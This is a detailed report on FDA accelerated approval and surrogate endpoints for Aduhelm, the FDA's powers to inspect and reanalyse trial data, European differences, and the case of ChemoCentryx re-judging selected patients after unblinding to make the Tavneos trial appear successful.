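The most tempting evidence for a surrogate is that patients with better readings do better. In *Longitudinal clinical outcomes after amyloid clearance in aducanumab phase 3 studies* (2026), Pang, Brothers and colleagues, mostly from Biogen, pooled patients on the drug in EMERGE and ENGAGE. They found that patients whose plaque had cleared by week 78 had declined less than those whose plaque had not.

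This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Among people with pneumonia, those whose fever drops first usually recover first, but a drug that only lowers temperature will not kill the bacteria. Similarly, patients whose plaque cleared may have started with less of it, had milder disease or tolerated more infusions, any of which could explain their slower decline. Random assignment in the original trials does not rule out these explanations, because both groups in this comparison took the drug.

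What a regulator needs to know is whether a drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on patients. To find out, researchers compare whole trials. For each trial, let *a* be the difference in plaque between the drug and placebo groups, and let *b* be the difference in clinical decline. They then fit a line through the trials:

*b* = *c* + *k* × *a* + error

For a good surrogate, *c* is close to zero, since a drug that doesn't change the surrogate shouldn't change the outcome much. The slope *k* is large enough to matter, and the errors are small enough to predict *b* fairly accurately from *a* for a new drug. Ideally, researchers have individual patient records from many trials, so they can study the relationship among patients and among trials together. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (Chen, Hutchison and colleagues, 2026) describes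 this approach, along with older ones that use a single trial and rarely work well in practice.

Surrogate measures call for caution because some have misled the FDA before. It once approved several drugs, including encainide and flecainide for irregular heartbeats, based on their effects on surrogates that seemed obviously relevant. Later trials showed that those surrogates predicted patients' outcomes poorly.

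### What the amyloid trials show

The first systematic attempt to do this for amyloid appeared in the BMJ in February 2021, before the FDA switched to plaque. Ackley, Zimmerman and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of reductions in amyloid levels on cognitive change in randomized trials*, combined 14 trials of drugs that target amyloid. They used a method called instrumental variable analysis, which relies on the fact that chance decides who gets the drug. If the drug affects a patient's mind only by lowering amyloid, then the benefit of lowering it by one unit is

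(difference in outcome between the groups) ÷ (difference in amyloid between the groups)

This calculation compares the groups created by randomisation, so it avoids the problem with comparing patients who cleared their plaque with patients who did not. It does assume that the drug affects thinking only by removing amyloid. If a drug also harmed thinking in some other way, the calculation would make amyloid removal look less useful than it is.

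The estimated effect of lowering amyloid on memory and thinking was close to zero. A reduction of 0.1 units on the amyloid scale improved scores on a 30-point memory and thinking test by 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.1. The biggest reductions in any trial were about 0.3 units, which would correspond to a gain of 0.1 points. By comparison, patients who carry the APOE ε4 variant lose 0.7 to 1.3 points more per year than patients who do not.

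This was a real warning, but it did not prove that removing plaque is useless. Some of the drugs had hardly changed amyloid levels, so their trials provided little evidence about the effects of removing it. The researchers could not get data for 20 of the 34 trials that seemed to qualify. They also showed that the result was fragile, because adding one hypothetical trial about the size of EMERGE, with a large benefit, would have raised the estimate to 0.094 and moved the interval just above zero.

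In 2022 Eisai and Biogen reported that lecanemab, another antibody that removes plaque, had slowed decline in a large trial called Clarity AD. In 2023 Eli Lilly reported the same for donanemab in another large trial, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2. The table applies the division above to these trials and to the high dose of aducanumab. Its figures come from Santos and da Silva, except for the aducanumab clinical results, which come from *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease*.

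| Trial and drug | Plaque removed, compared with placebo (centiloids) | Decline prevented, compared with placebo (CDR-SB points) | Points per 10 centiloids |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE, aducanumab | 64.2 | 0.39 | 0.061 |
| ENGAGE, aducanumab | 53.5 | −0.03 | −0.006 |
| Clarity AD, lecanemab | 59.1 | 0.45 | 0.076 |
| TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, donanemab | 88.2 | 0.67 | 0.076 |

These are rough figures. In the aducanumab trials only some patients had scans, and the donanemab numbers come from patients with low or medium levels of tau. The exact match between lecanemab and donanemab is partly luck, because each clinical result has a wide margin of error. Still, the three trials other than ENGAGE gave similar results.

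The BMJ group revised its view after the new results came in. In *Estimated effects of amyloid reduction on cognitive change*, Ackley, Wang and colleagues (2023) concluded that people with a range of starting beliefs should now infer a small benefit. Santos and da Silva put the revised estimate at roughly 0.06 CDR-SB points for every 10 centiloids. At that rate, a drug would have to remove about 167 centiloids to prevent one point of decline, but donanemab, the most powerful of these drugs, removed 88.

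Researchers estimate that the smallest difference a person would notice is about one point for someone with mild cognitive impairment and about two points for someone with mild dementia. Defenders of the drugs prefer percentages. *Beyond the Cochrane review*, a 2026 reply to critics, describes the lecanemab result as a 27 percent slowing of decline, which is the same 0.45-point difference divided by the 1.66 points that the placebo group lost in 18 months. Whether the gap keeps growing matters more than how it is expressed, because a half-point benefit that doubled every year or two would soon be worthwhile. Some results from follow-up studies of up to 36 months are encouraging, but all the participants were eventually on the drug, so the studies can't show how untreated patients would have fared.

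Roche's gantenerumab removed about as much plaque on average as aducanumab, but both of its large trials failed. Chen and colleagues still count this as support for the surrogate, because the clinical effects were about as small as the other trials would predict. Many of them work for Biogen, and one, Samantha Budd Haeberlein, had represented the company in the working group with the FDA. They may be right about the statistics, but if a drug can remove that much plaque and still fail, plaque removal is a poor guide to whether patients will notice any benefit.

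The dispute resumed in 2026, when a team led by Francesco Nonino published a review for Cochrane, an organisation known for its careful summaries of medical evidence. The review covered 17 trials of seven antibodies, with 20,342 patients. The average effect was about 0.29 points on the CDR-SB, and the team concluded that successful removal of amyloid does not seem to produce a meaningful benefit. Santos and da Silva object to that conclusion. Four of the seven antibodies removed little or no plaque, or removed it incompletely, so the average can't show what happens when a drug removes it well. Van Weehaeghe, Varrone and colleagues (2026), in *Letter to the editor*, raised the same objection on behalf of Europe's nuclear medicine association.

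Nonino's team replied that they had also analysed each drug separately, and that none reached the threshold for a noticeable difference. This is a good answer to whether the drugs are worth taking, but a weaker one to whether removing plaque does anything. On that second point, the team fell back on the 2021 BMJ analysis, which was too early to include the large trials of lecanemab and donanemab. The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Removing a lot of plaque probably slows decline a little over 18 months, though the average patient may not notice.

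Better data could settle more of this. Methods for testing a surrogate properly have existed for years, but companies have restricted access to individual patients' records, as Ackley, Flanders and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reanalysis of the A4 Study to Formally Evaluate Amyloid Removal*. Outside researchers have mostly had to work with published averages, while Biogen's staff could analyse each patient's data.

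### Was the FDA right after all?

The FDA can make a respectable case for its decision. Accelerated approval allows for some uncertainty about benefit. The agency told the Committees that it had relied on three drug programmes, not just Biogen's, and that some of the data had not been available to the advisers in November 2020. Full results from a mid-sized trial of donanemab appeared in March 2021, and from one of lecanemab in April. In both trials, treated patients lost plaque and declined more slowly. The officials who supported the decision included the heads of the FDA's cancer and biologics centres, who had not spent a year working with Biogen. The larger trials of both drugs later succeeded, leading to ordinary approval for lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024.

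The FDA's decision to rely on plaque looks better today than its critics expected, but the later trials vindicate it only in part. They measured decline directly and found that two other drugs slow it. They don't explain ENGAGE's result. The new evidence from early 2021 was also a strong reason to consult the advisers again, since it bore on a question they had never considered. If the FDA had consulted them again, it might have reached the same decision with a much stronger claim to have tested it first.

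The surrogate would probably not have come up in April 2021 if the clinical case had gone well. The FDA had listed accelerated approval as an option in June 2019, then set it aside until its experts rejected standard approval. Plaque may have been a defensible surrogate, but the agency chose it only after seeing which endpoint had worked.

### After the approval

Three members of the advisory committee resigned within weeks of the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, then halved it. Aduhelm earned just $3 million in 2021. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies, and Biogen soon dismantled most of its sales operation.

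The FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to finish the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit and until February 2030 to report it, so patients could have been taking the drug for more than eight years before anyone knew whether it worked. Congress addressed such delays in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It must set the trial's terms, such as enrolment targets and a completion date, by the day of approval, and companies must report their progress about every six months. The act also made it easier to withdraw a drug whose trial fails, and it created a council of senior FDA officials to keep the use of accelerated approval consistent. These rules would have shortened the wait for an answer on Aduhelm, but they would not have made plaque a more reliable surrogate for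 clinical benefit.

Biogen took Aduhelm off the market in 2024, saying it wanted to put its resources into other Alzheimer's treatments, including lecanemab. It ended the confirmatory trial at the same time, so the conflict between the EMERGE and ENGAGE results will probably never be resolved.

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the FDA's parent department, then checked whether Aduhelm was an isolated case. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) covers a sample of 24 drugs, including Aduhelm, and identifies concerns about three. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers, its advisory committees or both. For two of them, it had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan, and for one, records of some meetings with the company appeared to be missing. The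 problem therefore appears to have been uncommon but not unique to Aduhelm.

HHS OIG recommended that the FDA keep proper records of its meetings with companies and define which applications must go to the new accelerated approval council for advice. The FDA accepted the recommendation on records but rejected the one on the council. In May 2026 HHS OIG closed the first as implemented and the second as unimplemented.

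## What can a drug regulator see and check before approval?

The FDA can see almost any record behind a drug trial, as long as it knows the record exists. A company seeking approval must hand over reports of all its studies and data on individual patients, so the agency's statisticians can rerun the analysis. FDA inspectors can also visit the hospitals, the contractors and the company, and copy their records, but they visit only a small fraction of trial sites. The agency therefore relies heavily on what the company discloses, with penalties for lying. AI auditors have no powers as complete as the FDA's, which makes the FDA's a useful working model.

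### What the company must hand over

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States files a new drug application (NDA). A federal regulation, 21 CFR 314.50, lists what it must contain. *Content and format of an NDA*, in the online federal rulebook (eCFR), requires the company to include reports of all investigations of the drug that it sponsored, favourable or not, and any other relevant information it has obtained from any source. If it abandoned a controlled trial, it must still include the protocol and a short account of the results. It must also include unpublished papers and studies of the drug for other diseases.

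If companies could choose which trials to submit, Biogen could have sent the FDA EMERGE without ENGAGE. (As an antibody, Aduhelm went through a parallel application for biological products, which has its own rules.)

The company must also supply data on each patient in its main controlled studies. For every patient who died or left a study because of an adverse event, including those on placebo, it must add the case report form, on which trial staff record what happened to the patient. The FDA can ask for more forms and data, and if the company takes longer than 30 days to answer, the agency may extend its review. The company must also list the contractors that took over any of its duties in a trial and the trials in which it checked case report forms against original patient records. Both lists help inspectors decide where to go.

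### Running the analysis again

Companies now send most patient data to the FDA as electronic datasets in standard formats. Some hold the data as staff collected them, and others hold values derived for the analysis, such as whether each patient counts as in remission. A statistician with both can recompute the main result, check that the derived values follow from the collected ones, and test how much the result depends on particular choices in the analysis.

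In the invented trial from earlier, 60 of 100 patients recovered on the new drug and 46 of 100 on the standard treatment, with a p-value of about 0.047. Suppose four of the 60 missed their final visit, and the company counted them as recovered because they had been well the month before. If a statistician at the agency counts them as not recovered, the comparison becomes 56 against 46 and the p-value rises to about 0.16. The company may have had a decent argument for counting them as recovered, but the statistician now knows that the trial's success depends on that choice.

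Re-analysis is limited because the agency starts from the company's dataset. If someone changed a patient's outcome before preparing that dataset, the FDA's statistician will reproduce the same wrong result.

The statistical analysis plan commits the company to a main endpoint, a statistical test, a rule for missing data and a definition of which patients the analysis includes. The company should finish the plan before unblinding, so that nobody can choose the rules to suit the results. FDA regulations (21 CFR 314.126) require an adequate trial to minimise bias by the people who analyse the data, as well as by patients and observers.

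A reviewer can easily compare the plan with the analysis, but it's harder to establish that the plan came first. The FDA can ask the company about this in a written information request. According to the Federal Register notice on Tavneos, the agency sent one in December 2020 because the planned analyses differed from those in the original protocol. It asked when the company had finalised its documents and when it had unblinded the trial, but the FDA was relying on the company for the answers.

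### One result, from the chart to the application

Suppose a woman in a trial of a drug for inflamed blood vessels comes to her hospital for the week-52 visit. Her doctor finds no active disease, records this in her chart, and notes that she recently took steroid tablets for asthma. A coordinator copies the relevant facts into an electronic case report form. The contractor's staff query anything missing or contradictory, and somebody from the company may compare the form with the chart.

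A committee of specialists who don't know which treatment she received then decides whether she is in remission. Because she took steroids for another condition, the answer depends on how the protocol treats such use. Once the committee has ruled on every patient, the contractor locks the database and the statisticians break the blind. Her result counts for one percentage point in the remission rate of her group of 100. The company puts that rate in its study report and then in its application.

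The table shows what the FDA can check at each step.

| Step | Records | Who can check them, and the legal source |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital visit | Patient's chart and consent form | Inspectors at the hospital (21 CFR 312.62 and 312.68) |
| Entry in the trial database | Case report form and log of changes | Inspectors at the hospital, contractor or company (21 CFR part 11) |
| Decision on remission | The committee's rules and completed forms | Inspectors at the company or contractor (21 CFR 312.52 and 312.58) |
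| Lock and unblinding | Checklists, access logs and approvals for later changes | Inspectors at the company or contractor (21 CFR 312.52 and 312.58) |
| Analysis | Analysis plan and patient-level data | FDA statisticians, using the application (21 CFR 314.50(d)(6) and (f)) |
| Study report and summary | The company's written account | FDA reviewers, who compare it with the data (21 CFR 314.50(c) and (d)) |

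These checks work only if the records survive. Doctors who run trials must keep patients' case histories, including hospital charts, for at least two years after the FDA approves the drug. Inspectors may read and copy them. Doctors don't normally have to reveal patients' names, but they must if inspectors need to study particular cases more closely or have reason to think the records are not genuine.

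Part 11 requires electronic records to have an audit trail, which is a secure log that records the time of every entry, change and deletion. A change must not hide the earlier value. If someone switches the woman's outcome from "not in remission" to "in remission", both values should remain in the system, with the date of the switch. But an inspector can't tell from the log whether the person who asked for the change already knew the trial's result, and would have to work that out from the unblinding date, the access records and perhaps the company's emails.

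### How much the FDA inspects

The FDA inspects trials through its bioresearch monitoring programme, partly to verify the accuracy and integrity of the trial data that companies submit (FDA, *CDER BIMO Metrics Fiscal Year 2023*, 2024). Its staff use on-site inspections, investigations and remote assessments, according to the law firm Akin's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Best Practices for Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections*. Section 704(a)(5) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers inspections of research sites and facilities. In 2022 Congress told the FDA to describe how it carries out these inspections, and the agency did so in *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025). The consultancy The FDA Group notes that this guidance created no new legal requirements.

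The best-known figure on inspection coverage dates from 2007, when the HHS inspector general found that the FDA had inspected only 1 percent of clinical trial sites in fiscal years 2000 to 2005. The agency's data were too limited for it to manage its inspection programme effectively, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Management Issue 7*.

More recent figures count inspections rather than giving the share of sites inspected. The total rose from about 650 in fiscal year 2021 to more than 1,000 in 2024, and had again passed 1,000 in 2025 when the law firm Hogan Lovells wrote *FDA BIMO inspection trends*. Not all of these inspections concerned drugs, since FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* covers six of the agency's centres, including those for medical devices, tobacco and animal medicines. Without a current count of trial sites, nobody can tell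 from these totals whether coverage has risen above 1 percent.

The 1 percent figure probably understates the scrutiny of an important trial, because inspectors concentrate on the trials behind pending applications. But even there they see only a sample, such as the two clinical sites they visited for Aduhelm. Suppose a trial has 150 sites and three of them falsify records. If inspectors visit four sites at random, the chance that they reach at least one of the three is

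1 − (147/150 × 146/149 × 145/148 × 144/147) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent. Inspectors can do better than this by choosing their sites, for example those with many patients or suspiciously tidy numbers. Patient-level data help here as well, since a summary won't show that one hospital's readings barely vary.

More hospital visits would do little to catch data altered at the company. Hogan Lovells found that inspections of the doctors who run trials have traditionally outnumbered those of companies, contractors and other bodies, and that all ten of the programme's warning letters in 2025 went to such doctors. A dishonest doctor can usually corrupt only the data from one site, whereas someone at the company with access to the central database might alter outcomes from any site without changing the hospital charts.

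### What happens to a company that misleads the FDA

Under rules adopted in 1985, the FDA may refuse to approve a drug, or withdraw an existing approval, if the company leaves out a report of one of its own studies without explaining why, according to FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*. It can also refuse approval if the application contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or if the company won't let inspectors see the relevant records.

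A false record in one application also casts doubt on the company's others. In 1991, after a scandal over bribery and faked tests in the generic drug industry, the FDA adopted its Application Integrity Policy. If the agency finds a pattern of wrongdoing that raises doubts about a company's data, it can stop reviewing the company's pending applications until it is satisfied that the data are reliable. The company normally has to pay outside consultants to audit the data. This penalty is heavy for a firm with several drugs under review, but much lighter for one whose only drug the FDA has already approved.

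The main remedy for an approved drug is withdrawal under section 505(e) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Among other grounds, the FDA must withdraw approval if it finds that new information, taken together with the old, leaves the drug without substantial evidence that it works, or that the application contains an untrue statement of a material fact. Withdrawal for an untrue statement doesn't require proof of intent to deceive, so the ground is much easier to establish than fraud. But the agency must first give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and the drug normally keeps its approval in the meantime.

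When the FDA proposed withdrawing Tavneos on both grounds, it argued that the company should not get another chance to analyse the same data. Otherwise, the agency said, other companies would have a reason to deceive it, because the worst they could expect if caught would be having to try again. This argument about incentives seems right to me, though withdrawal would also affect patients who have few other treatments, as the agency acknowledged.

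Anyone convicted of a federal felony connected with the development or approval of a drug is permanently barred from working for any company that has an approved or pending drug application. The law on debarring companies is narrower and mainly concerns applications for generic drugs. Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove what the person knew, so winning a criminal case is harder than withdrawing a drug's approval.

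### How Europe differs

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs for the European Union and advises the European Commission on whether to authorise them. Its assessors have long relied on the companies' own analyses. According to *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials*, they receive clinical summaries, or individual patient data as PDF listings, which are hard to analyse.

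The EMA's drug committee has the legal power to request patient-level data in a form ready for analysis, but it doesn't receive them by default, as Rueckbeil (2024) explained to patient and professional groups in *Clinical trials raw data pilot*. An assessor therefore needs a reason to be suspicious before requesting the data, and is unlikely to find one in a polished summary.

In September 2022 the EMA began a pilot in which companies volunteer their patient-level data. *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications. In a survey of participants, 83 percent saw some added value for the assessment, such as a better understanding of the results or fewer questions for the company, and 93 percent saw some for choosing which trial sites to inspect. The opinions of a small group who had agreed to take part are weak evidence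 that the data led to better decisions. Participants also reported that expertise varied across Europe's national agencies and that the agencies needed more statisticians and programmers.

The pilot had received 13 applications by December 2025, according to EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026). A voluntary scheme can show whether re-analysis is practical, but it is badly suited to catching misconduct because a company with something to hide can decline to take part. The EMA seems aware of this, since Psarelli (2025), in *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, listed applications from uncooperative companies among those that might get a deeper statistical analysis in future.

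Europe is moving towards the American approach. The European Parliament gave final approval to new drug legislation on 25 November 2026. It enters into force on 23 December, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The law expressly permits the EMA to use personal health data from clinical trials in its decisions, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Unpacking the EU Pharma Package* (2026). The Commission's original proposal went further, envisaging that companies would routinely submit patient-level data with first applications. Pink Sheet's *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data* reported that the EMA was aiming to start routine submission in 2028.

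### What the public can see

The EMA has been more open with companies' documents than the FDA has. In October 2016 it began publishing the clinical reports that companies submit, with more than 100 available at the start, according to Citeline's *It's Started*. It suspended most new releases in 2018, around the time it moved from London to Amsterdam, and resumed them in 2023. Outsiders can check a journal article against these reports, which are much longer.

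The FDA publishes more of its own reasoning. When it approves a new drug, it posts its reviewers' assessments, including statistical reviews, so readers can see where its staff disagreed. It doesn't routinely publish the companies' full study reports. Neither agency routinely publishes patient-level data, partly to protect patients' privacy and partly because companies regard much of it as confidential.

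### Records the inspector doesn't know about

Much of an inspector's work is comparing the patient's chart with the case report form, the form with the database, and the database with the report. Each comparison needs two records, and the inspector has to know that both exist.

Suppose a company locks its database, sees that the trial has failed, changes some outcomes and locks the database again. The second database will match the report written from it, and the FDA's statisticians will get the same p-value as the company. The analysis plan will also look sound, because it does predate the lock that the company disclosed. The company has broken its duty to report everything relevant, but nothing in the submission will show that the first result was left out.

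The maker of Tavneos answered the FDA's December 2020 question by giving the date of the second database lock, as if it had been the only one. Checklists, emails and a form approving later changes contained evidence of the first lock, and the FDA had the authority to request all of them. Without a tip-off, someone would have had to ask the contractor for the database's complete history, including every lock and unlock, instead of checking only the date the company supplied.

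## How did altered trial results get Tavneos approved?

ChemoCentryx, the company that developed Tavneos, sent the FDA an analysis showing that its trial of the drug had succeeded and left out an earlier one showing that it had failed. According to the FDA, two of the company's staff saw the earlier result and had a specialist reassess the outcomes of nine patients they had picked, which turned the failure into a success. Amgen, which bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, confirms the main events but calls the changes legitimate corrections. The FDA learned of the changes more than three years after approving the drug, and only because shareholders had sued.

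The FDA gave Tavneos ordinary approval in October 2021 because more patients appeared to reach lasting remission with it. Aduhelm, by contrast, got accelerated approval based on a surrogate measure. Remission matters directly to patients, but deciding who was in remission required judgments that could be revisited later.

### What the trial had to show

Tavneos (avacopan) treats severe ANCA-associated vasculitis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels and can badly damage the kidneys or lungs. Doctors usually treat it with a steroid, such as prednisone, plus a second drug that suppresses the immune system. Long courses of steroids can cause diabetes, high blood pressure and fractures, so a drug that reduced patients' need for steroids would be useful.

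The pivotal trial, ADVOCATE, randomly assigned 331 patients to avacopan or a tapering course of prednisone, on top of standard treatment. It measured remission at week 26 and sustained remission at week 52. Patients were in remission if they scored zero on a standard scale of disease activity and had taken no steroids for vasculitis in the previous four weeks. Sustained remission meant remission at both points with no relapse in between.

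A trial like this can show either non-inferiority, meaning that the new drug is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin (here 20 percentage points), or superiority, meaning that it is better. ChemoCentryx first proposed to test only non-inferiority at week 52, but in 2016 the FDA told the company that it would not consider the drug for approval unless the trial showed superiority at week 52.

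Some patients were hard to classify. A patient who took steroids for asthma could still count as in remission, because only steroids taken for vasculitis ruled out remission. A patient with no assessment near the scheduled date counted as not in remission, but an unscheduled visit within a set window could replace the missing assessment. ChemoCentryx gave these decisions to a blinded committee of specialists chaired by David Jayne. The committee's charter prohibited changes to the database after it was locked.

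### Fifteen days in November 2019

On 4 and 5 November 2019, staff at Medpace, the contractor that managed the trial data, confirmed that they had entered all of it, verified it against the sources and resolved every query. They then locked the database and broke the blind. Pirow Bekker, ChemoCentryx's chief medical officer, received the main results on 8 November. The p-value for superiority at week 52 was 0.1025, above the threshold of 0.05.

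The next day Bekker asked Huibin Yue, the director of biostatistics, to have the result verified. "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here," he wrote in an email quoted in the FDA's Federal Register notice (2026). Checking a disappointing result is reasonable, and the first check was fair. Yue asked Medpace to compare the committee's decisions in the database with those on the paper forms, without using the treatment groups. On 12 November Medpace reported finding nothing wrong, and an outside statistician, Chao Wang, validated the analysis.

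The FDA objects mainly to what happened later that day. By the agency's account, Yue searched the unblinded data for patients who had a disease score of zero, had recently taken steroids and had been judged not in remission. He and Bekker also looked at how the committee had handled early and unscheduled visits. They chose nine patients, six on avacopan and three on prednisone.

On 13 November Yue asked Wang to recalculate the p-value as if five avacopan patients had been reclassified as successes and no prednisone patients had. Wang replied that the result would be significant, so Yue and Bekker knew before anyone had reassessed any cases that these changes would be enough.

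Bekker spoke to Jayne on 14 November, and Medpace sent Jayne a file on each of the nine patients. The files did not show which drug each patient had taken, but each included a table highlighting the fact that might change the decision, such as an unscheduled visit or the use of steroids. Jayne reclassified five avacopan patients as being in sustained remission, as Wang's calculation had assumed. Medpace locked the database for the second time on 20 November. The p-value was now 0.0132, and avacopan was ahead by 12.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.6 to 22.3.

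### The nine patients

The table follows the one in the FDA's notice but replaces the patients' identifiers with numbers. The reasons come from the defence Amgen (2026) filed in July.

| Patient | Reason for judging again | Remission at week 26 | Sustained remission at week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prednisone 1 | Unscheduled visit | No → Yes | No (left the trial early) |
| Prednisone 2 | Steroids for another condition | No → Yes | No |
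| Prednisone 3 | Both of the above | No → Yes | No (left the trial early) |
| Avacopan 1 | Steroids for another condition | No → Yes | No → Yes |
| Avacopan 2 | Data-entry error | No → Yes | No → Yes |
| Avacopan 3 | Unscheduled visit | No → Yes | No → Yes |
| Avacopan 4 | Steroids for another condition | No → Yes | No → Yes |
| Avacopan 5 | Steroids for another condition | Yes | No → Yes |
| Avacopan 6 | Steroids for another condition | No → Yes | No |

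The application depended on superiority at week 52, and all five changes at that point favoured avacopan. The week-26 changes look fairly balanced, since Jayne changed three decisions in the prednisone group and five in the avacopan group.

Including the three prednisone patients made the list look more balanced than it was, because they could not have changed the week-52 result. Two had left the trial too early to be assessed, and the third had taken steroids that ruled out sustained remission. Nobody asked Jayne to reconsider their week-52 outcomes.

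Each group had about 165 patients, so five changes raised avacopan's remission rate by about three percentage points, which was enough to turn a failed trial into a successful one.

### Why blinding the judge was not enough

Jayne did not know which patients had taken avacopan, so he could not have favoured them deliberately. The bias came from the choice of cases. People who knew both the treatment groups and the first result had made that choice before he saw any files.

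An invented example shows how this works even if every new decision is correct. Suppose researchers give a useless drug to 100 patients and the standard treatment to another 100, and 50 people in each group are truly in remission. In each group, the committee wrongly fails six patients who are in remission and wrongly passes six who are not, so the errors cancel out and the recorded result is 50 remissions in each group.

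Now someone who knows which group each patient is in sends the six drug patients who were wrongly failed back for review. A blinded judge correctly passes all six. The result becomes 56 against 50, although the drug does nothing. The judge made no mistakes, but nobody sent back the six drug patients who had wrongly passed, or any of the errors in the other group.

Yue's search was one-sided in the same way. It covered only patients whom the committee had judged not in remission, so it could not find any who had been wrongly judged in remission. It also looked only for particular kinds of mistake, mainly over steroids and missed visits, and would not have caught a disease score that was too low or a relapse that the committee had overlooked.

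The patient listed as Avacopan 3 shows how knowing the result can affect judgment. At a blinded data review meeting on 24 October 2019, Bekker listed this patient among those who counted as failures because their response at week 26 could not be assessed. After unblinding, he and Yue proposed the patient for a new decision, saying the committee had misapplied the rule on missing data. Their reading of the rule may have been correct, since Duke University's experts later agreed with the outcome. But Bekker adopted it only after he knew that the patient was on avacopan and that the trial had failed.

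A company that finds possible mistakes after unblinding can avoid this bias by having a blinded panel reassess every patient, or every patient who meets a rule written without knowledge of the treatment groups. It would still need to report both results, because running the analysis twice makes a success by chance more likely, even if nobody has selected the cases.

### What ChemoCentryx told the FDA

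ChemoCentryx applied for approval in July 2020 and submitted only the second analysis. Amgen points out that FDA staff recomputed the main results from the committee's decisions and got the same figures as the company. This checked the arithmetic, but it could not reveal the five changes because the decisions already included them.

The agency came close to finding out on 9 December 2020, when it asked ChemoCentryx about the dates of the analysis plan and the unblinding. The company replied that the plan was final before "the freeze of the study database, which occurred on 20 November 2019".

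That answer addressed the reviewers' immediate worry, that the company had written the plan after seeing the data. The plan was dated 28 October 2019, before either lock, so ChemoCentryx could have given the date of the first lock, 5 November, and still shown that it had not written the plan to suit the results. But disclosing both dates would have prompted the FDA to ask why the company had locked the database twice.

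The company also omitted the first lock from its study report. It gave 20 November, the date of the second lock, as the date the database was locked, and said that treatment assignments had stayed hidden from the study team until after that. This was false, because the team learned the assignments between the two locks.

ChemoCentryx did disclose some other changes. The report described "minor" errors that staff had found after database lock in a secondary measure, a score of lasting damage from vasculitis, and included both the original and the revised tables. The company evidently knew how to report a late correction, but it did not disclose the changes that reversed the trial's main result.

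The FDA was divided over the application even without this information. The primary review team recommended against approval, and in May 2021 the outside advisers voted 10 to 8 that the drug's benefits and risks supported approval. The director of the relevant FDA division then recommended approval, partly because patients had few other options. He also relied on the significant result at week 52 and on the belief that a large trial with quality controls would be less vulnerable to bias. The FDA says he would not have recommended approval if he had known the facts.

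### How the first analysis came to light

Shareholders sued ChemoCentryx on 5 May 2021, the day before the advisers met, alleging that it had misled investors. The case lasted four years, and lawyers questioned Yue and Bekker under oath in 2024. The shareholders' lawyers hired Marc Walton, a physician, as an expert witness. His report described the first analysis, the choice of nine patients and the trial calculation of the new p-value.

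Walton's report is dated 25 September 2024, but the plaintiffs did not file it with the court until 29 May 2025, and their lawyers sent it to the FDA in late June. Amgen says it learned of the re-judging through the lawsuit, so both sides apparently knew about it for many months before the regulator did. A private dispute over share prices is an unreliable way to discover a problem with a medicine, because if the parties had settled early, the FDA might still not know.

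The FDA wrote to Amgen on 23 July 2025, asking for a full account with emails and raw data. Amgen replied on 22 August and confirmed the main facts in Walton's report. A week before that reply, the court had dismissed the shareholders' suit, ruling for ChemoCentryx without a trial. Amgen emphasises that the shareholders failed to show that ChemoCentryx's statements to investors were false. The FDA notes that the court's opinion did not address the alleged manipulation of data. The dismissal therefore doesn't settle whether the trial result was reliable or whether ChemoCentryx misled the FDA.

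### Amgen's defence

In January 2026 the FDA asked Amgen to withdraw Tavneos voluntarily. Amgen refused, and on 27 April the agency formally proposed withdrawal, citing both a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works and untrue statements in the application.

Amgen accepts that the re-judging "would not align with the approach Amgen would have taken" and calls it unfortunate that ChemoCentryx did not mention it in the application. But it denies that anyone manipulated data. It argues that nobody altered a patient's symptoms, disease score or medical records, and that Jayne applied existing rules to existing facts. The nine patients came from both treatment groups, and Medpace recorded the changes in the trial's master file, where an inspector could have found them.

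The records count somewhat in ChemoCentryx's favour, because its staff did not destroy the evidence. But keeping them was a poor substitute for telling the FDA, whose reviewers asked about the dates and received an incomplete answer.

Amgen also argues that the trial's procedures allowed the re-judging. The committee's charter described how to send a case back, and a separate document let certain staff check the unblinded results for "completeness and internal consistency". The FDA says that the charter allowed a case to go back only if a hospital had changed the underlying data, which had not happened here, and that it prohibited changes to decisions after the database lock. The FDA's argument is stronger, because permission to check results for consistency is unlikely to include permission to choose which patients' results are re-judged.

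Amgen argues that people had noticed some of the errors before unblinding. On 24 October 2019 Medpace pointed out that four of the nine patients had taken steroids for conditions other than vasculitis, and Bekker agreed that they could count as in remission. Nobody sent the four cases back to the committee at the time. Amgen reasonably says that knowing the results cannot have influenced this earlier opinion.

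But only two of those four patients were among the five whose week-52 outcomes changed. A rough interpolation between the trial's two p-values suggests that changing just those two outcomes would have given a p-value of about 0.05, too close to the significance threshold to tell whether the result would have met it. Duke's experts later reassessed the patients and disagreed with the change for one of the two.

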